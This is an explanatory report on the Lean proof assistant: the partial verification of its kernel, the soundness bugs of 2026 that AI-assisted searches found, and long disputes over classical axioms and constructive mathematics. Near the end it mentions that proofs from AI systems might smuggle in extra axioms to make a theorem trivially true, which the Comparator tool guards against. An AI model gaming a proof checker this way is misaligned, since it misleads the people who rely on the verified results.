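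Carneiro has verified only part of the kernel. Assuming the conjectures above, he has proved that when the main functions for inferring types, evaluating expressions and testing definitional equality succeed, their results follow from the formal rules. The proof takes the collection of earlier definitions as fixed. He has not yet verified the process of adding a new definition, a step the kernel needs to be usable.

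Inductive types are the largest gap in Lean4Lean's formal theory. The code handles them, but the theory does not yet specify which computation rules a declaration should generate, so there is nothing to verify the code against.

The work has exposed a soundness bug. Lean stores a number with each expression to record which variables are still unbound, and does something similar for universe levels. When the number grew too large for its field, the code reported an error but continued with 0, which means no unbound variables. Carneiro could use this to derive Prop ≡ Type. He found the bug when he could not prove a lemma and worked backwards. Lean now crashes when the number overflows. His correctness proof still uses an assumption about this code that is false in Lean's logic, although no input that can actually occur violates it.

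### The kernel bugs of 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's kernel added features for speed, and these introduced bugs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several within weeks. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited incomplete checks on nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. Lean fixed the bug in version 4.32.2 on 28 July.

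Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August (Lean, 2026), fixed two bugs directly related to the theory above. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the first with the company's internal models and reported it. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. After accepting a ≡ b and b ≡ c, it would also accept a ≡ c, even if a direct test would have rejected it. Accepting a ≡ c is correct in the ideal theory, where definitional equality is transitive, but the kernel's answer depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. A crafted declaration could use this to make the kernel generate a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, which is enough to prove False. The developers replaced the groups with a record of the exact pairs tested. They also made the kernel check each recursor it generates, which it had not done before.

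The second bug made the kernel skip a proof irrelevance check. To decide whether a type is a proposition, the kernel computed the type's own type and checked whether the result was Prop. If the computation got stuck on something that was not a universe, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition instead of reporting an error. It then skipped the guard that stops users from extracting data from proofs. The kernel now rejects the term unless the computation ends in a universe. The developers had to apply this fix twice because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the faulty test.

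Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on Machine Logic. He objects that Lean puts too much in its kernel, though he grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have more. In Isabelle's main logic, the code for inductive types works outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot by itself produce a false theorem. Lean's history supports him in this case, because Lean 3 translated nested inductive types into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel, and Lean 4 moved that work into the kernel for performance.

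De Moura's postmortem, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, treats the fault as an error in Lean's implementation, not its theory. He expects more such bugs. Openwall (2026) quotes him: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." His project relies on independent checkers to catch them. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) lists the C++ kernel, Lean4Lean and two Rust programs, nanoda and nanobruijn, and argues that disagreements between two kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. After the July bug, the organisation that develops Lean promised to invest in more independent checkers.

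The summer's results for this strategy were mixed. Nanoda rejected both known exploits of the caching bug, but it accepted the false proof that used the skipped check. It also accepted Kumar's disproof, because Kumar had exploited a separate nanoda bug that its developers had only just fixed. A false proof has to pass every checker that a user runs, so each extra one helps, but AI makes it easier to search all of them for faults. Paulson's remedy, a smaller kernel, would leave less code to search and would be easier to reimplement and verify. It is compatible with using several checkers.

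### Lean without built-in proof irrelevance

Rishikesh Vaishnav's thesis, *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti* (2026), measures the overhead of removing proof irrelevance from the kernel. Dedukti is a framework for exchanging proofs between proof assistants. It cannot easily express proof irrelevance as a computation rule, so Vaishnav first translates Lean proofs into a smaller theory called Lean⁻. In Lean⁻, "any two proofs of p are equal" is an axiom about propositional equality, and there is no K-like reduction.

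His tool, Lean4Less, is a modified Lean4Lean. Suppose p and q are proofs of the same proposition, and a definition supplies a term t of type T(p) where Lean expects T(q). Lean accepts t as it stands. Lean4Less uses the axiom to prove p = q, derives T(p) = T(q), and inserts an explicit conversion of t along that equality. He tested it on Lean's standard library and on a mathlib module about the ordered field of rational numbers, including everything the module depends on:

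| | Standard library | Mathlib module |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and theorems | 29,859 | 113,899 |
| Share that uses the removed rules | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Increase in size | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Increase in checking time | 36.0% | 10.6% |
| Time to translate | 18 min | 32 min |

This overhead is modest, but it was measured on libraries that the tool could handle. The tool also processed mathlib's basic file on the real numbers, but it used too much memory on larger parts of mathlib, and some single definitions took over ten minutes. Vaishnav does not know how much of this is unavoidable. The figures are also a poor guide to how much work people would have to do, since a program inserted all the conversions. Someone writing mathematics directly in Lean⁻ would have to supply them or rely on tactics to do so.

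Proving the translation correct would help with Carneiro's problem, because any proof of False in Lean could then be translated into one in Lean⁻, so the consistency of Lean⁻ would imply that of Lean. Lean⁻ should be easier to study, because the known examples of undecidability and non-termination use the rules it lacks. Vaishnav conjectures that type checking in Lean⁻ may be decidable and always terminate, perhaps under extra assumptions, but he has not proved either.

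## What do constructive mathematicians object to, and how has de Moura replied?

Constructive mathematicians do not assume that every proposition is either true or false, although this holds in Carneiro's set model and most Lean users reason that way. For them, proving "p or q" means proving p or proving q, and proving that a number exists means giving a way to find it. Excluded middle is then a very strong claim, because it would require a proof or a disproof for every open problem. Lean's rules without the axioms are compatible with this view. Constructive users mostly object that Lean's standard tools bring in the axioms where they aren't needed.

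### From choice to excluded middle

Lean's three axioms imply excluded middle by an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem, which Lean's documentation goes through in code. Take any proposition p.

1. Define two predicates on propositions. U(x) is "x = True, or p". V(x) is "x = False, or p".
2. Each predicate holds of something: U holds of True and V holds of False.
3. Use choice to pick a proposition u with U(u) and a proposition v with V(v).
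4. By definition, u = True or p holds, and v = False or p holds. If p holds in either case, we have p. Otherwise u = True and v = False, so u ≠ v. Either way, we have "p, or u ≠ v".
5. Now suppose p is true. Then U(x) and V(x) are both true for every x, so propext gives U(x) = V(x), and function extensionality gives U = V. Choice applied to the same predicate gives the same result, so u = v.
6. By step 5, if u ≠ v then p is false. Together with step 4, this gives "p or not p".

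Step 5 also relies on proof irrelevance. The two proofs from step 2 use different examples, so without proof irrelevance, choice could return different results even when U = V.

The axiom of choice gives a proof of "p or not p" for any proposition p, but such a proof cannot be used to build data. Choice also gives an element of Decidable p, a type of data that records whether p or not p holds. An if-then-else needs such an element, so choice lets a definition branch on any proposition, including one that nobody knows how to settle.

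### What still computes

According to Lean's documentation, every closed term (one with no free variables) of type Nat reduces to a numeral in the kernel if it uses no axioms. A term that uses propext or function extensionality may not. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 0 + x. These functions agree on every input, so function extensionality proves f = g. Converting the number 0 from Nat to Nat along that proof does nothing, but the kernel drops a conversion only when the two sides of the equality are definitionally equal. Since x and 0 + x are not, the term doesn't reduce to a numeral. Dropping every conversion would be unsafe because some conversions change the term's type.

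If you run the same term as a program, it prints 0, because the compiler erases the conversion along with the proof. The kernel's limitation still sometimes affects classical users. For example, the tactic *decide* proves a statement by having the kernel compute whether it is true, and it fails if the computation gets stuck.

Tiwari (2024) asked on the Lean chat, in *Batteries and LEM*, whether a program could still run if a tactic had introduced excluded middle into it. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, answered that it can, unless the program uses a classical principle to decide what data to return. His two examples use the tactic *by_cases*, which splits a proof or definition into the case where a statement holds and the case where it doesn't. A factorial function that splits on n = 0 compiles, because Lean can test whether n = 0. A function that takes a test p on the natural numbers and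 returns true if every number passes does not compile, because no program can check infinitely many cases. Lean reports that the definition depends on choice and suggests marking it noncomputable.

Miller also wrote a program that uses choice and still runs. It takes a test and a proof that some number passes it, and tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until one does. Lean requires a proof that this search stops. Miller's proof uses choice to pick a number N that passes, and the distance from the current number to N shrinks at every step. N appears only in the termination proof, so the compiler erases it.

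Constructive mathematicians disagree about whether to accept this program. François Dorais, a logician who said he was not a constructivist, explained the difference in the same thread. The Russian school accepts Markov's principle, which says that if it is impossible for every number to fail the test, the search will find one that passes. Errett Bishop's school, which Dorais considers closest to the calculus of inductive constructions, does not accept it. One can extract a bound on the search time from a constructive proof that the search ends, but with a classical proof the only way to get a bound is to run the program.

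A function without the *noncomputable* mark may also fail to compute anything. Lean accepts a function marked *partial* without a termination proof if its result type is nonempty, and the proof of nonemptiness can use choice. Dorais used this to define, for an arbitrary noncomputable function F, a function f that compiles without the *noncomputable* mark and is provably equal to F, but loops forever when run. Dorais thought this made the mark meaningless. Carneiro disagreed, because the mark still separates functions that have some code from functions that have none.

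### De Moura's answer in 2022

Koenders (2020), in *Intuitionism in Lean*, tested whether the bare system is neutral by formalising parts of a course on intuitionism in Lean 3. These included Brouwer's continuity principle, which contradicts excluded middle, and Koenders met no big problems. Koenders worked largely from first principles, so the thesis provides little evidence about the standard library.

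In March 2022, Rute (2022) asked in *Compartmentalization of axioms in Lean 4* whether Lean 4's library would keep classical reasoning separate. De Moura replied that the "bare-bones system can be used for constructive mathematics", but that "we are not trying to compartmentalize axioms". The simplifier *simp*, which rewrites expressions using known equalities, routinely uses propext. It also uses function extensionality to rewrite under "for all", and so depends on Quot.sound. The tactic by_cases uses excluded middle without checking whether it needs to.

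De Moura's main reason was that the developers had spent a lot of time avoiding these axioms in earlier versions, and he did not think it had been worth it. Lean 3's simp could rewrite with relations other than equality, which avoids propext, but users had to keep proving extra lemmas for it and hardly anyone benefited. He also thought that most computer scientists, like most mathematicians, do not care about constructivism. He argued that verifying software is hard enough already. If someone verified an implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, he asked, "would you really care whether the proof is constructive or not?" He said he did not like sending users away, but that people interested in constructive mathematics should consider Agda or Coq.

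The TLS argument works for programs, since the compiler erases the proof anyway, but it does not address a point Reid Barton raised two months later, that even a classical mathematician can get more out of a constructive proof. A topos is a mathematical setting with its own internal logic, in which excluded middle can fail. Barton pointed out that all of Lean's rules and axioms except choice hold in any topos with enough universes. A theorem about abelian groups proved without choice is therefore also a theorem about sheaves of abelian groups, which are families of groups that vary over a space. Barton thought it would be easy to remove choice from the core library, because the only uses he had seen came from by_cases on equalities and inequalities between numbers.

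De Moura asked whether anyone needed this now or only might need it one day. He said he had spent a lot of time on special cases that nobody ever used. Carneiro suggested a status, borrowed from the programming language Rust, for features that interested volunteers maintain without any promises from the core developers. De Moura liked the system but said that intuitionistic logic was now "not supported", because even a volunteer's change takes time to review and can get in the way later. The team was busy moving mathlib to Lean 4, and he expected to have time for lower-priority changes afterwards.

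### The argument over split

In August 2023, Reinke noticed that a simple lemma about the minimum of two numbers depended on all three axioms, although it has an easy proof using only propext (*How classical is std4?*). The cause was *split*, a tactic that breaks an if-then-else or a pattern match into cases. It used excluded middle to get the cases of an "if", but every "if" in Lean comes with a way to decide its condition, which *split* could have used instead.

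Dorais wrote a patch that did this. Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had already warned that such changes were unlikely to get into core for now, and the patch did not get in. Jun Yoshida, who was doing constructive work related to computational topology, had been re-proving basic library theorems to avoid choice, and the names of his versions sometimes clashed with those of the originals. When he tried a build of Lean with the patch, a library lemma that had depended on choice used only propext.

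A month later Konstantoulas (2023), in *Confusing axioms in trivial theorem*, found an even simpler case, the statement that a list starting with l has l as its first element. Its proof is a single refl, yet it too depended on all three axioms. The notation for "element 0 of this list" automatically runs a tactic to prove that the list is long enough, and that tactic used arithmetic lemmas whose proofs used split. Supplying the length proof by hand removed the dependence on the axioms.

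Konstantoulas wanted to prove things from the weakest reasonable assumptions, though he was not a constructivist. Kevin Buzzard told him that de Moura had not seen Lean's classical design block an impactful project. Konstantoulas called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy", since nobody will start such a project if reading an element of a list already requires choice. Carneiro agreed, saying that Lean was "becoming more aggressively anti-intuitionistic over time" and that even a really simple fix led to a long discussion and no progress, followed by complaints about the maintainers' time.

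Buzzard defended de Moura, drawing on a podcast and on de Moura's replies to the request to fix split. As Buzzard understood it, de Moura expected constructive users to follow one change with a request for another. Buzzard thought that these users, who could not get split changed, should write their own tactics. But Eric Wieser pointed out that de Moura did not want copies either. He quoted a message in which de Moura told Carneiro he was disappointed that Carneiro was considering copies of simp and split for Std, the extended standard library that Carneiro maintained. De Moura feared that duplicates would fragment the system and confuse users. Buzzard conceded Wieser's point.

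The maintainers' argument about the burden on classical users is much stronger for definitions than for this patch. Buzzard had given a good example in 2022. A valuation v measures the size of elements of a ring, and one of its axioms says that v(a+b) is at most the maximum of v(a) and v(b). A contributor had written the constructive version, "v(a+b) ≤ v(a) or v(a+b) ≤ v(b)", which is equivalent in classical logic but was so awkward to use that the mathlib developers replaced it. A change like that would make classical users' work harder every day, whereas the patch to `split`, which Wieser put at nine added lines, would have barely affected them.

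By September 2024 Lean's developers had fixed the `split` tactic. Miller explained that someone had shown that the old behaviour stopped tactics from constructing some data, and that the core developers like to see concrete applications, which for them did not include avoiding axioms in proofs. Carneiro said that their attitude to similar changes seemed the same, and that he was not sure he wanted to look for more unnecessary uses of choice "just to start another fight".

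The next case involved *omega*, a tactic that proves facts about whole-number arithmetic. In *Omega adds unnecessary axioms*, Parsa (2025) reported that his definition of the real numbers as sequences of rationals depended on choice. He traced this to library lemmas such as "a + b = b if and only if a = 0", which Lean proves with omega. Parsa's own proof needed only propext. Proving the two directions separately with omega also removed choice, though Quot.sound remained. Henrik Böving replied that the core team did not consider this a problem, and that the usual answer to such requests was that they were not worth the time.

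### Excluded middle as a hypothesis

Agda users instead make classical principles hypotheses of the theorems that need them, so a reader can see from a theorem's statement what it assumes. Martín Escardó (2020), in *Hanging out with the Lean crowd*, explained on the Agda mailing list that one can define a type EM that states excluded middle, and then prove "EM implies the Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem". (The theorem says that if each of two sets embeds in the other, there is a one-to-one correspondence between them.) One can also take choice as a hypothesis and prove EM from it.

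Escardó compared excluded middle to the parallel postulate, which holds in some geometries and not in others, so asking whether it is true only makes sense for a particular geometry. Similarly, excluded middle fails if types are spaces, because all functions between them are then continuous, but it holds, along with choice, if types are classical sets. He wanted to be able to use any of these assumptions without always having to.

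Lean's logic allows this style. Koenders, for example, proved in Lean that excluded middle is equivalent to the rule that "not not p" implies p, treating each as a hypothesis. But such a hypothesis is informative only if the proof's tactics don't also bring in choice as an axiom. Classical mathematicians would also have to add the hypothesis to theorems throughout much of their library, with little benefit unless they want to reuse them in a topos.

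### Reading the list of axioms

Lean users instead rely on #print axioms, which lists the axioms a proof uses, including those used by the lemmas and definitions it depends on. If Classical.choice is missing from the list, the theorem does not need it. Because the list covers only that proof, another proof may avoid Classical.choice even when it appears.

A theorem's list of axioms can also change when its source does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on propext and Quot.sound in Lean 4.35.0, and on Classical.choice as well in 4.36.0. The theorem relies on a standard fact about testing numbers for equality, and Lean 4.36.0 uses a different library proof of that fact. This gives some support to de Moura's view that removing uses of choice is not a one-off job. Someone would have to test for them in every release.

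Some classical mathematicians want a finer distinction than `#print axioms` provides. Olšák (2026), in *marking definitions as arbitrary*, proposed tracking which definitions depend on the particular element that choice returns. Many don't, because they use choice only inside a proof or to pick the only element that satisfies a condition, but `#print axioms` lists `Classical.choice` for these too. Violeta Hernández replied that being more careful about choice would annoy everyone for the convenience of "like five people", and that "that ship sailed long ago".

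People who check proofs from strangers or AI systems use the list for a different purpose. A dishonest or careless author could add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial. *Comparator*, a tool from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this. The user supplies the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof has the same statement, uses no other axioms and passes the kernel. Its example configuration permits only propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. A constructive user could delete Classical.choice, but Comparator would then also reject proofs in which a tactic had used choice unnecessarily.

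The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified in November, uses no axioms outside the same list. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran #print axioms on the proof's five main theorems and found only propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound.
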